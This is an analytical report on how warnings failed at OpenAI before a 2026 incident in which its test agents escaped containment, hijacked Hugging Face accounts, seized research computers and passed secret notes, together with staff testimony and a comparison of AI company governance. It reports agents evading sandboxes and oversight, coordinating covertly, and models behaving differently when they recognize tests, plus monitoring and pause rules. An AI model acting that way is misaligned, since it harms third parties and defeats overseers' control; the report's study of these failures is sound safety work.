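OpenAI asked for an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their 91-page report, published on 26 August, describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, about 700 of whom joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents sent about 70,000 messages. OpenAI missed activity on this scale, and took about a week after the attack to discover that its own agents were behind it.

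The investigators could not establish why. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI limited the scope to events between 7 and 13 July. That period began the day the company restarted the tests and ended six days before the alert that finally led it to stop. It left out the May observation, the June alert and the 5 July incident. Even within that week, the agreement covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies.

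Within these limits, the investigators had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and let them talk to staff. The investigators took no payment. But they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so their work gives almost no independent support to the timeline above.

Other relevant events fell outside the agreed week. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were hijacking Hugging Face user accounts and looking for flaws in the site as early as May. Later in July, agents took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. In *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely complained that the public still did not know what the takeover had involved.

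The commission that investigated the Challenger accident could question engineers and managers under oath about the evening before the launch. Nobody has published comparable testimony from the people on call at OpenAI on 27 June, or from whoever approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Courts or state governments may produce better evidence. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents.

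### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

Ordinary weak security is part of the explanation. OpenAI had stronger protections on its public products than on these tests, partly because it wanted to measure what the models could do without restrictions. It later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure in the same test when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

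Outside security researchers also describe OpenAI as slow to welcome bad news. In July the firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote disparagingly about the lengths the researchers had gone to. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. According to 凤凰网, his report made little progress until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company.

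Poor security better explains how the agents got out than why people let the test continue. Even with weak defences, OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June, when its monitoring had worked and staff had correctly identified the source of the alert. It is also hard to attribute everything to habits peculiar to OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

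Release pressure explains the reply to the two employees well, but it explains later decisions less convincingly. The model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so it had no launch date. Outside investigators estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company did release, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Staff might still have hurried the tests because the tests all shared the same people and computers, or because working fast had become a habit. Nothing published so far links a release date to the on-call advice in June or the restart in July.

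There is better evidence that information did not reach the people who needed it, because OpenAI admits it, and companies rarely volunteer that staff saw a problem six weeks before it got out of hand. But this explanation also suits the company, because it puts the fault on procedures. Leaders would be at fault if they had understood what was happening and continued. The outside lawyers involved in OpenAI's investigation had reason to care about this difference.

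OpenAI also seems to have underestimated its models. It had tested the environment meant to contain the agents but did not expect them to find so many unknown weaknesses. After the breach, AI safety experts thought the company's models had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Someone who believes agents cannot get far will see little reason to stop a test when the agents misbehave.

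This mistake happened partly because information was lost. The team that saw agents on the internet in May had direct evidence that the restrictions could fail. If the people on call in June lacked that evidence, they would naturally have trusted the restrictions more. Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents applies to the technical side of this, since several unknown flaws combined in a way nobody had predicted. The theory does not excuse the lost information, because people could recognize that agents had repeatedly got around their restrictions without predicting how they would do it next.

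The most plausible account combines these explanations. Executives in a hurry declined to improve monitoring, so the company relied on staff noticing problems by chance or through general security alerts. Staff noticed several problems, but nobody connected them, and people who overrated the company's defences judged each one tolerable. The claim about executives comes from a newspaper report, and the rest comes mainly from OpenAI's own account.

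### Size, funding, publicity and secrecy

Secrecy has the strongest support of the four features, but only in the accidental form that Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy. Different groups did different jobs, and what one learned did not reach another. Army rules had kept physics from the staff at Oak Ridge, but there is no public evidence that a similar rule prevented the May team from talking to the leaders of the July response. If OpenAI had such a rule, compartmentalization would also be a cause.

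OpenAI also withheld information from outsiders. It disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it, but did not explain that the trouble had begun in May until staff spoke at a conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). In another incident, agents took over a German wiki forum. According to Collins's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (2026), OpenAI kept this quiet for weeks and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it.

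Such delays may stop other companies from learning in time that their own tests are unsafe. But they can't explain why OpenAI missed the signs in May and June, because people inside the company had already seen them. The wiki case is better evidence of how the company handles embarrassing news.

The executives cited the need to release models on time, which is close to what theories of production pressure would predict. But a release date can come from a public announcement, a promise to customers, a rival's plans or an internal target, and the newspaper's account does not specify which. The emails are therefore suggestive evidence of publicity pressure and stronger evidence of deadline pressure in general.

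The effect of OpenAI's size is harder to judge. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of an AI security company, blamed OpenAI's very rapid growth and its focus on beating competitors. Growth could easily explain why teams did not know what others had seen, since new staff may not know whom to tell and old reporting habits stop working. In a small company, staff might have connected the observations through informal conversation. But the two employees wrote directly to top executives, so layers of management can't have filtered out their warning. OpenAI staff also said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Stuckey made many everyday security decisions themselves, so a warning, once sent, could have reached the top quickly.

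The published evidence doesn't show that a short funding horizon caused the breach. OpenAI may have hurried because investors expected growth, but nobody has produced an email or meeting record that mentions them. Competition alone could have produced the same urgency, as it did at Boeing, which had plenty of money when it rushed the 737 MAX.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and stopped all its training by 25 July. It also paused a major stage of training for its newest models intended for release, moved staff to security and safety work, and delayed the release of a model called Astra. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company called the cost and delay significant.

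OpenAI also began requiring that software check the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they used tools in this kind of training or in tests. The two employees appear to have wanted something close to this. The company promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its technical report also includes a plan to centralize incident response, which could help if separate teams again hold different parts of the evidence.

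The most interesting organizational change is the new rule on severe alerts, which gives responders 30 minutes from being paged to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, on-call staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule uncertainty is enough reason to stop. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the boosters would fail.

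The rule could still fail if the software doesn't classify an alert as severe, or if staff under pressure become too willing to call alerts false, which is more likely when false alarms are frequent. If 95 of every 100 severe alerts were false, responders would soon expect the next one to be false. Thirty minutes is also a short time to investigate agents that work much faster than people. OpenAI could test the rule by planting realistic alerts and publishing how often responders paused the activity.

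The safeguards were unreliable at first. In September OpenAI disclosed that its newest model had got past them and reached the internet. A review then found earlier, unnoticed cases of unauthorized access. The company again paused training of its most advanced models and started a wider review of their behaviour. This time it paused because of what a model had done inside the company, without waiting for another company to report an attack.

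On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI had already trained the model.

This is good evidence that safety concerns could stop a release at OpenAI, even with strong competitors. It is weaker evidence of a lasting change in culture, because executives had unusually strong reasons to listen. State officials were investigating the company, and another breach would have been far more embarrassing than the first. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also fired three researchers at about the same time. They allege that it punished them for speaking about safety or working with outsiders, which the company denies.

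The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra also had an advantage over the two employees who had written to executives months earlier. The researchers could point to a breach known across the industry and to newer cases of models reaching the internet without permission. The two employees had been asking for better monitoring, which would have made that kind of evidence easier to produce.

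## What AI company staff have said about raising concerns

The public knows about the emails that two OpenAI employees sent before the Hugging Face breach only because reporters saw them. Other staff at AI companies have spoken for themselves in research interviews, open letters and resignation posts. They can describe pressures that seldom appear in incident reports, such as the worry that a question will annoy a manager. But these accounts come only from people who chose to speak, and their employers often reply briefly or not at all.

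### What software engineers did about their concerns

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners about ethical concerns from their work and interviewed 21 of them (*It's about power*, 2023). The respondents had been coding for 17 years on average, and 35 worked at firms with at least 1,000 employees. The researchers recruited them through Twitter, programming forums and a developer meetup, so people with a story to tell were more likely to take part. The study therefore shows what can happen to such concerns, but not how common they are.

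What happened when staff had a concern depended largely on how far it called the business into question. One engineer reported an error in safety simulations for construction cranes. Several well-publicized crane accidents had put everyone on edge, and a big investigation traced the error to data entry. The same engineer objected to software that rounded off map coordinates when deciding who could buy insurance, because it would wrongly refuse some people. He suggested sending borderline cases for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another interviewee, who worked for a payday lender, thought objecting was pointless because he objected to payday lending itself.

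Managers on the Manhattan Project welcomed Edward Teller's worry that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but not Leo Szilard's petition against using it. Similarly, an AI company is more likely to listen to an engineer who says a safety test is broken than to one who says the company should not build the model.

Some engineers got the result they wanted by raising practical objections instead of their real concerns. A researcher who disliked a project to identify people from photographs told his managers that the team was too small to do it. They switched to the easier task of checking whether two photographs showed the same person. This was the result he wanted, but his managers never had to weigh his real concern, so he would have had to make a new case if they had found more staff.

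Other respondents did poor work on purpose, moved to another project or resigned. One of those who resigned learned that the company had hired a replacement. But when an engineer working on hospital software told his manager that he would rather lose his job than rush out an update that might harm patients, management reconsidered the update.

Money and immigration status affected who could take such risks. Respondents with savings found it easier to refuse, while those on American work visas might have to leave the country if they lost their jobs and did not find another quickly. Frontier AI researchers usually earn far more than most engineers, but those on visas have the same problem. Some respondents also found it harder to object when their boss was friendly. One said working remotely had helped because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

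One interviewee in the study recalled an employer that sold user data to advertisers when it was desperate for revenue. The interviewee thought almost anyone would do something "uncomfortable" to avoid closing the business. This agrees with the earlier calculation about a company short of cash, though it is only one person's recollection.

A later survey suggests that silence is common. Researchers in Oslo analysed 2024 responses from 421 developers. According to IT Brew (2026), over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if their work put them in a compromising position.

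### Ethics staff without the power to stop a launch

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees' employers had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand staff. The researchers contacted more than 150 people. Many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because company lawyers had advised them not to talk.

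Those who agreed mostly described their colleagues as pleasant and willing to help. They struggled because they had no authority over products. Product managers decided how to spend a team's time, and senior leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. A former employee of a large technology company said that nobody had been hostile to her suggestions, but that teams told her they had no time because they had to launch.

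Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, shortly before release, when changes were hardest to make. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage. A company could therefore reduce the conflict between safety and deadlines by asking for objections earlier, without moving any deadlines. This would not help with dangers that appear only once the model exists.

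The ethics staff also had to prove their case in numbers. One intern's team had to find evidence that leaving the platform alone would lose the company more money than slowing people's use of it. He never saw evidence that strong. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar burden before the Challenger launch. The intern also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing, which made it hard to learn what earlier teams had tried.

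In an interview for the study, a director at a large company said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been protecting his employer, or the criticism may never have reached him.

These interviews reveal more about the effects of deadlines than about those of secrecy or company size, because nearly all the interviewees worked at big companies and there were no small ones for comparison. Most of the concerns were also about unfair treatment of users. Staff who fear that a model could help someone build a weapon may find it easier to get an executive's attention, because the possible harm is much larger.

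### One week to test GPT-4o

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4o, the first major model to go through its new procedure for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, that some safety staff felt pressured to hurry. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a party to celebrate the launch. The testers then compressed their work into a single week despite employees' complaints.

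A member of the preparedness team, which was in charge of the tests, said a week had been long enough to finish them. In April, knowing that time would be short, he had agreed with company leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of the model that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed beforehand and hired evaluators in several cities. He denied that the team had skimped, but also said, "Let's not do it again." A company spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future.

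The fallback plan is the most important detail because it made bad news easier to act on. OpenAI could have kept its launch date and party even if the newest version had failed. But the plan was useless against a danger that took more than a week to discover. The company had also warned the advisers reviewing the results that they would have little time.

Both sides agree that the date came first and the tests had to fit it, so this is some of the best testimony on deadlines at an AI company. It is less clear that publicity was responsible, because the company's leaders chose the date themselves. Nobody quoted in the report claimed that the tests had missed a danger, and many employees had expected the model to pass.

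Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control far more capable AI, resigned a few days after the launch. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). OpenAI broke up his team and moved its work into other research groups. William Saunders, an engineer who had left in February, said safety work was "rushed and not very solid" because of shipping dates.

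Other insiders were more positive. Leike's co-leader, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, left the same week and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. The member of the preparedness team said his group had the full support of top executives. His account doesn't necessarily contradict Leike's, since executives may have been more willing to support a team testing the next product than one studying problems that might be years away.

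### Agreements not to criticize

OpenAI's standard exit papers barred departing employees from criticizing the company, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, refused to sign. He said his shares were worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald.

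The news site Vox revealed the agreements in May. OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the clause. The company promised to remove the clause from its standard papers and release former employees from it.

Even if OpenAI never enforced the clause, the threat could keep people quiet. Like Joseph Rotblat at Los Alamos, they could leave but not speak out. The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore nearly useless as evidence, because satisfied and frightened former employees would both have stayed quiet.

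On 4 June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported their argument that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They wanted the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to report risks, and support open criticism. Several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because, according to Kokotajlo, they feared retaliation.

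Held answered that staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. This only partly addressed the signers' complaint that confidentiality rules let them speak only to the companies that might be ignoring the problem. OpenAI had legitimate secrets to protect, such as how it trained its models, but an agreement could protect those without stopping anyone from saying that the company had rushed a test. The clause against criticism barred such statements.

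Kokotajlo's account also shows that access to the chief executive is not enough to bring about change. He said that in 2023 he told Altman the company should "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. No manager filtered out the concern before it reached Altman, and Kokotajlo did not say that anyone punished him for raising it. It is hard to judge whether Altman heeded the concern without knowing what he considered afterwards.

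### Three dismissals in October 2026

Over two years later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026. OpenAI said the same day that an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

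On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms. They denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site, about new OpenAI models whose reasoning was harder to monitor. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and other journalists also reported separate accounts from each of the three.

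| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Account of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation. | OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. |
| Wang | Helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. | OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. |
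| Balesni | Tested models for misbehaviour and studied how to monitor their reasoning. Took part in the Hugging Face investigation. | He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter said that board members and executives had supported his work with outsiders, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. |

OpenAI denied retaliating against the three researchers it dismissed. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." A spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI did not directly answer when the news site TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken. ABC News' *OpenAI fires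 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI said publicly on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

There is too little evidence to decide who is right. Wang agrees that she opened an email she should not have read, so the dispute is about whether this was serious and whether it was the real reason for her dismissal. Korbak's case depends on what he told METR, which neither side has disclosed. By the time of the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which popularized Wang's term "pacing" for limits on the speed of AI development. There is no public sign that OpenAI fired anyone for signing. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI dismisses everyone who speaks about safety, but it doesn't show whether the company treats people who work closely with outsiders more harshly.

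The three also wrote that communications about their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They no longer worked at OpenAI and had an interest in making this claim, but frightened employees could hardly confirm it under their own names. The claim is plausible even if the dismissals were justified. If a researcher at OpenAI exchanges messages with METR every week and hears that the company fired a colleague over such messages, but not which ones, the only sure way to stay safe is to write less. According to the letter, OpenAI had also been developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, which would make it even harder for employees to tell which messages were allowed.

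Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, took a middle position. According to 凤凰网, he did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret, but he thought it essential to know what type of information the three had allegedly mishandled. OpenAI could describe the type without revealing the information. It could also survey staff anonymously about whether they feel free to raise concerns, as Boeing did during the development of the 737 MAX, and publish the results.

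This case shows why secrecy towards outsiders is hard to separate from safety work inside a company. Someone had to explain OpenAI's systems to METR so that it could investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that person could easily disclose too much. Korbak and his colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside evaluators less access. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, which included placing outside auditors within the company.

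### Too busy to change

David Robinson complained about pace and staffing. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework for catastrophic risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. On 3 October 2026, two days after the news of the dismissals, he announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned because the company's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) gives extracts from TechCrunch.

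Robinson wrote that OpenAI works by trial and error, which guarantees occasional failures, and that these failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear plants or busy airports, with careful planning and layers of backup. In three and a half years, however, he had never met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had a chance to think about large ones.

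The remark about colleagues reflects whom one employee happened to meet, so OpenAI may well have had such people elsewhere. It also isn't certain how much they would help. Barkett and colleagues counted it as an advantage that AI companies employ many people who have studied disasters, but reading about a reactor accident doesn't give someone the experience of shutting down a reactor. An experienced nuclear engineer would know how to organize a second check and how managers react to an expensive delay. They might be less useful in judging whether a strange test result matters, because nobody has decades of experience with the newest models.

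Robinson also wrote that he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. If so, most of his colleagues had joined within the previous three and a half years, and few could have remembered how the company handled earlier warnings. This supports the suggestion that rapid growth contributed to the loss of information before the Hugging Face breach. It also means that a company can have the problems of both a new organization and a large one.

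His account resembles the case of the busy hospital nurses who worked around problems instead of fixing the causes. In the published extracts, he did not allege that anyone had suppressed his concerns. If he was right, encouraging staff to speak up would achieve little unless the company also gave them time to work on what they found.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Only days earlier, OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Pusateri also listed changes under way, including tighter security in test environments and more work with outside evaluators. This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI never slows down, but it leaves largely open whether staff have time to plan between emergencies.

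### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth ahead of safety. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", but did not say why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The letter might refer to a launch that went ahead too soon or to a general worry about the world, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic's organization.

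Zoë Hitzig was more specific when she resigned from OpenAI the same week. She objected to its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought might lead to manipulation of users. She linked a possible harm to how the company makes money, though not to how soon its investors expect results.

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported a split between researchers and executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than 20 interviews with people who knew about internal discussions. Some researchers wanted to pause the training of new models, while others were confident that people could stay in control. Concerns centred on unreleased models, which can behave well when they recognize a test. Staff also accused management of putting the AI race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026), a summary of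 the Axios article.

A gap between staff and executives is normal, since managers in the nuclear industry also rate safety culture higher than their workers do. Some leaders at Anthropic also voiced concerns. In September its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, wrote publicly that there was some chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He later said that Anthropic would not speed up training or release until it was confident enough in its safety. Critics can reply that the company still kept developing more powerful models.

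Testimony about the other large companies is more scattered. One current and one former employee of Google DeepMind signed the 2024 open letter. Andrew Strait, who used to work there on ethics and policy, told The Washington Post that outsiders have no real assurance that AI companies follow their own policies, but he was talking about the whole industry. The best-known case at Google concerns Timnit Gebru, who left in 2020 while trying to publish a paper on the harms of large language models. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) describes her departure as a firing, but Google said she had resigned. Years later, several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed at other companies cited her case as proof that speaking up was risky.

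Frances Haugen is still the best-known witness on Meta, but her evidence concerned Instagram, not frontier models. At xAI, two co-founders quit within 24 hours in February 2026. Entrepreneur magazine grouped them with researchers who had left over safety but quoted neither on the subject, so their departures should not count as safety protests without better evidence.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

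Employees who are content at work rarely write open letters, which can distort public accounts of disputes. The GPT-4o case shows how much. Without the anonymous member of the preparedness team, readers would know about the party but not the fallback plan. Equally satisfied colleagues may have had useful details about other disputes but no reason to call a reporter.

Many critics were also worried about AI before their employer gave them any reason to be. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. Almost any launch schedule will look reckless to someone who believes that, so his descriptions of events, such as the conversation with Altman, are more useful than his judgement that OpenAI was reckless. But companies hire safety researchers partly because these researchers worry about such things, so it would be a mistake to dismiss their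 concerns for that reason.

Some readers of Robinson's essay wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Others joked that people discover their principles after making a fortune. Disclosure would be useful, but wealth mainly explains when people speak up. Widder and colleagues found that savings made it easier to act on a concern. A critic who still holds shares also stands to lose money if the criticism hurts the company. Robinson admitted to hiring a public relations firm, which is a reason to read his phrasing carefully but not to doubt that he led the work he described.

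Confidentiality can hide the company's side of a dispute as well as the employee's. OpenAI may be unable to explain what was in the executive's email without revealing the secret it accuses Wang of reading. It may also have kept quiet to protect the three researchers' reputations, or because its case was weak. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. An independent reviewer with access to the messages could, but neither side has reported such a review.

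Finally, staff may criticize a company more if it tolerates criticism, just as the more open hospital wards reported more errors. The three fired researchers said they could disagree openly at OpenAI until the week of their dismissal. Reporters are also more likely to pursue a complaint about ChatGPT than one about a lesser-known model. The small number of public critics at xAI could mean that its staff are satisfied or afraid, or that the people who care most about safety never went to work there.

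## Comparing AI companies with different owners, sizes and funding

Comparing whole companies might explain why staff at only some of them complain in public. The obvious candidates are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, a small company that Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI.

Most of the facts in the table come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes twice a year. It covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the table dates any facts from other times. The ratings of revenue pressure are judgements based on how each company funds its operations. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a company gives a model before a user's first message.

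| Company | Headcount | Owner | Main funding | Pressure for revenue soon | Publishes its models' instructions? | Who handles safety concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unknown | Investors, staff and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which has control | Investors and sales | High | Behaviour rules, but not system prompts | An advisory group that leaders can override, and a foundation committee |
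| Anthropic | Unknown | Investors, founders and staff; filed to list its shares in October 2026 | Investors and sales | High | Behaviour rules and its apps' system prompts | A Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Unknown; parent company about 183,000 (end of 2024) | Google | Google's advertising and other sales | Medium | Neither | Unclear who could halt a release against executives' wishes |
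| Meta | AI unit unknown; whole company about 74,000 (end of 2024) | Public shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg in control | Advertising | Medium | Neither, but has promised behaviour rules | The chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk, under planned rules |
| xAI | Unknown | SpaceX, since February 2026 | Unknown since the takeover | Unknown | System prompts, last updated in December 2025 | No defined body |
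| Safe Superintelligence | About 10 (September 2024) | Founders and investors | $1 billion from investors (2024) | Low, by design | Unknown | Unknown |

Even the size of the safety teams is mostly unknown. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not say how many people were in them. The size of a parent company is a poor substitute because it includes people with no part in this work. Google's headcount, for example, includes engineers who work on maps and will never see a worrying test result at DeepMind.

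### OpenAI's nonprofit and its promise to help a rival

OpenAI began as a nonprofit because its founders wanted to develop AI without pressure to make a profit. It later set up a company to raise money, capped what investors could earn and left the nonprofit in control. Its charter also included a "merge and assist" promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most work). This would have removed the reason to rush when doing so was most dangerous.

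Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, made this clause his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. As the deal closed, he found out that it gave Microsoft the power to veto any such merger. The promise stayed in the charter, but Microsoft, which stood to lose a great deal of money, could now stop OpenAI from keeping it.

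In mid-2023, OpenAI also promised a fifth of its computing power to the team that Sutskever and Jan Leike led. The New Yorker reported that the team got 1% or 2%, on the oldest hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it. Much of the magazine's investigation relies on notes and memos by Amodei and Sutskever, who both now run competitors, so their opinions of Sam Altman deserve some caution. But OpenAI could easily use its own records to disprove the claims about the contractual veto and the team's share of computing power if they were false.

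In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company, then dropped that part of the plan the following May after public opposition. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit foundation kept control and held shares worth about $130 billion. The company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit.

The foundation can use its wealth for charity, but its shares also give it a reason to dislike delays. If postponing a model cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the foundation would lose $6.5 billion on paper. It could afford this, since no investor can force it to sell. Still, its directors would have to weigh a safety warning against money for medical research, which is harder than weighing it against a bonus.

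### Anthropic's trust, share listing and weaker pledge

Anthropic tried to solve this problem by giving power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial interest in the company. They choose a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change it.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the trust will elect most of the board, and that a single share held by the seven founders' company will carry 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Ordinary shareholders therefore could not replace the directors for delaying a model. They could still sell their shares, and employees who own shares would notice the resulting fall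 in price.

Anthropic also has large bills to pay. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing. The commitments equal about 13 years of sales at that rate. Anthropic will pay them over many years and its sales are growing fast, so it may manage easily. But it has to keep selling to pay its suppliers on time, and this pressure may keep its directors from taking a long view even if the trustees are patient.

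The trust did not stop Anthropic from weakening its safety pledge either. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company must have before it develops or releases more capable models. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell short, even if competitors did not. In February 2026, a third version replaced that commitment with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.

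There is a reasonable case for the change, because if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies might take the lead and the world could end up with more dangerous models. However, one of the index's reviewers thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also found weaker pause commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

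When a company pledges to pause only if its rivals do, its managers find it harder to act on a warning. Suppose four companies each make this pledge. An engineer at one of them might convince every manager there that a new model is dangerous, and the company would still carry on until the other three agreed to pause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust protects the company's directors from impatient shareholders, but it can't make a rival such as Google pause.

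### DeepMind, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a legal structure that would give them more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported at the time. DeepMind therefore has long-term funding similar to that of Bell Labs, but it is closer to the product, since its models now run in Google's search engine and many of its other services. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside the company could stop a release if executives wanted to go ahead.

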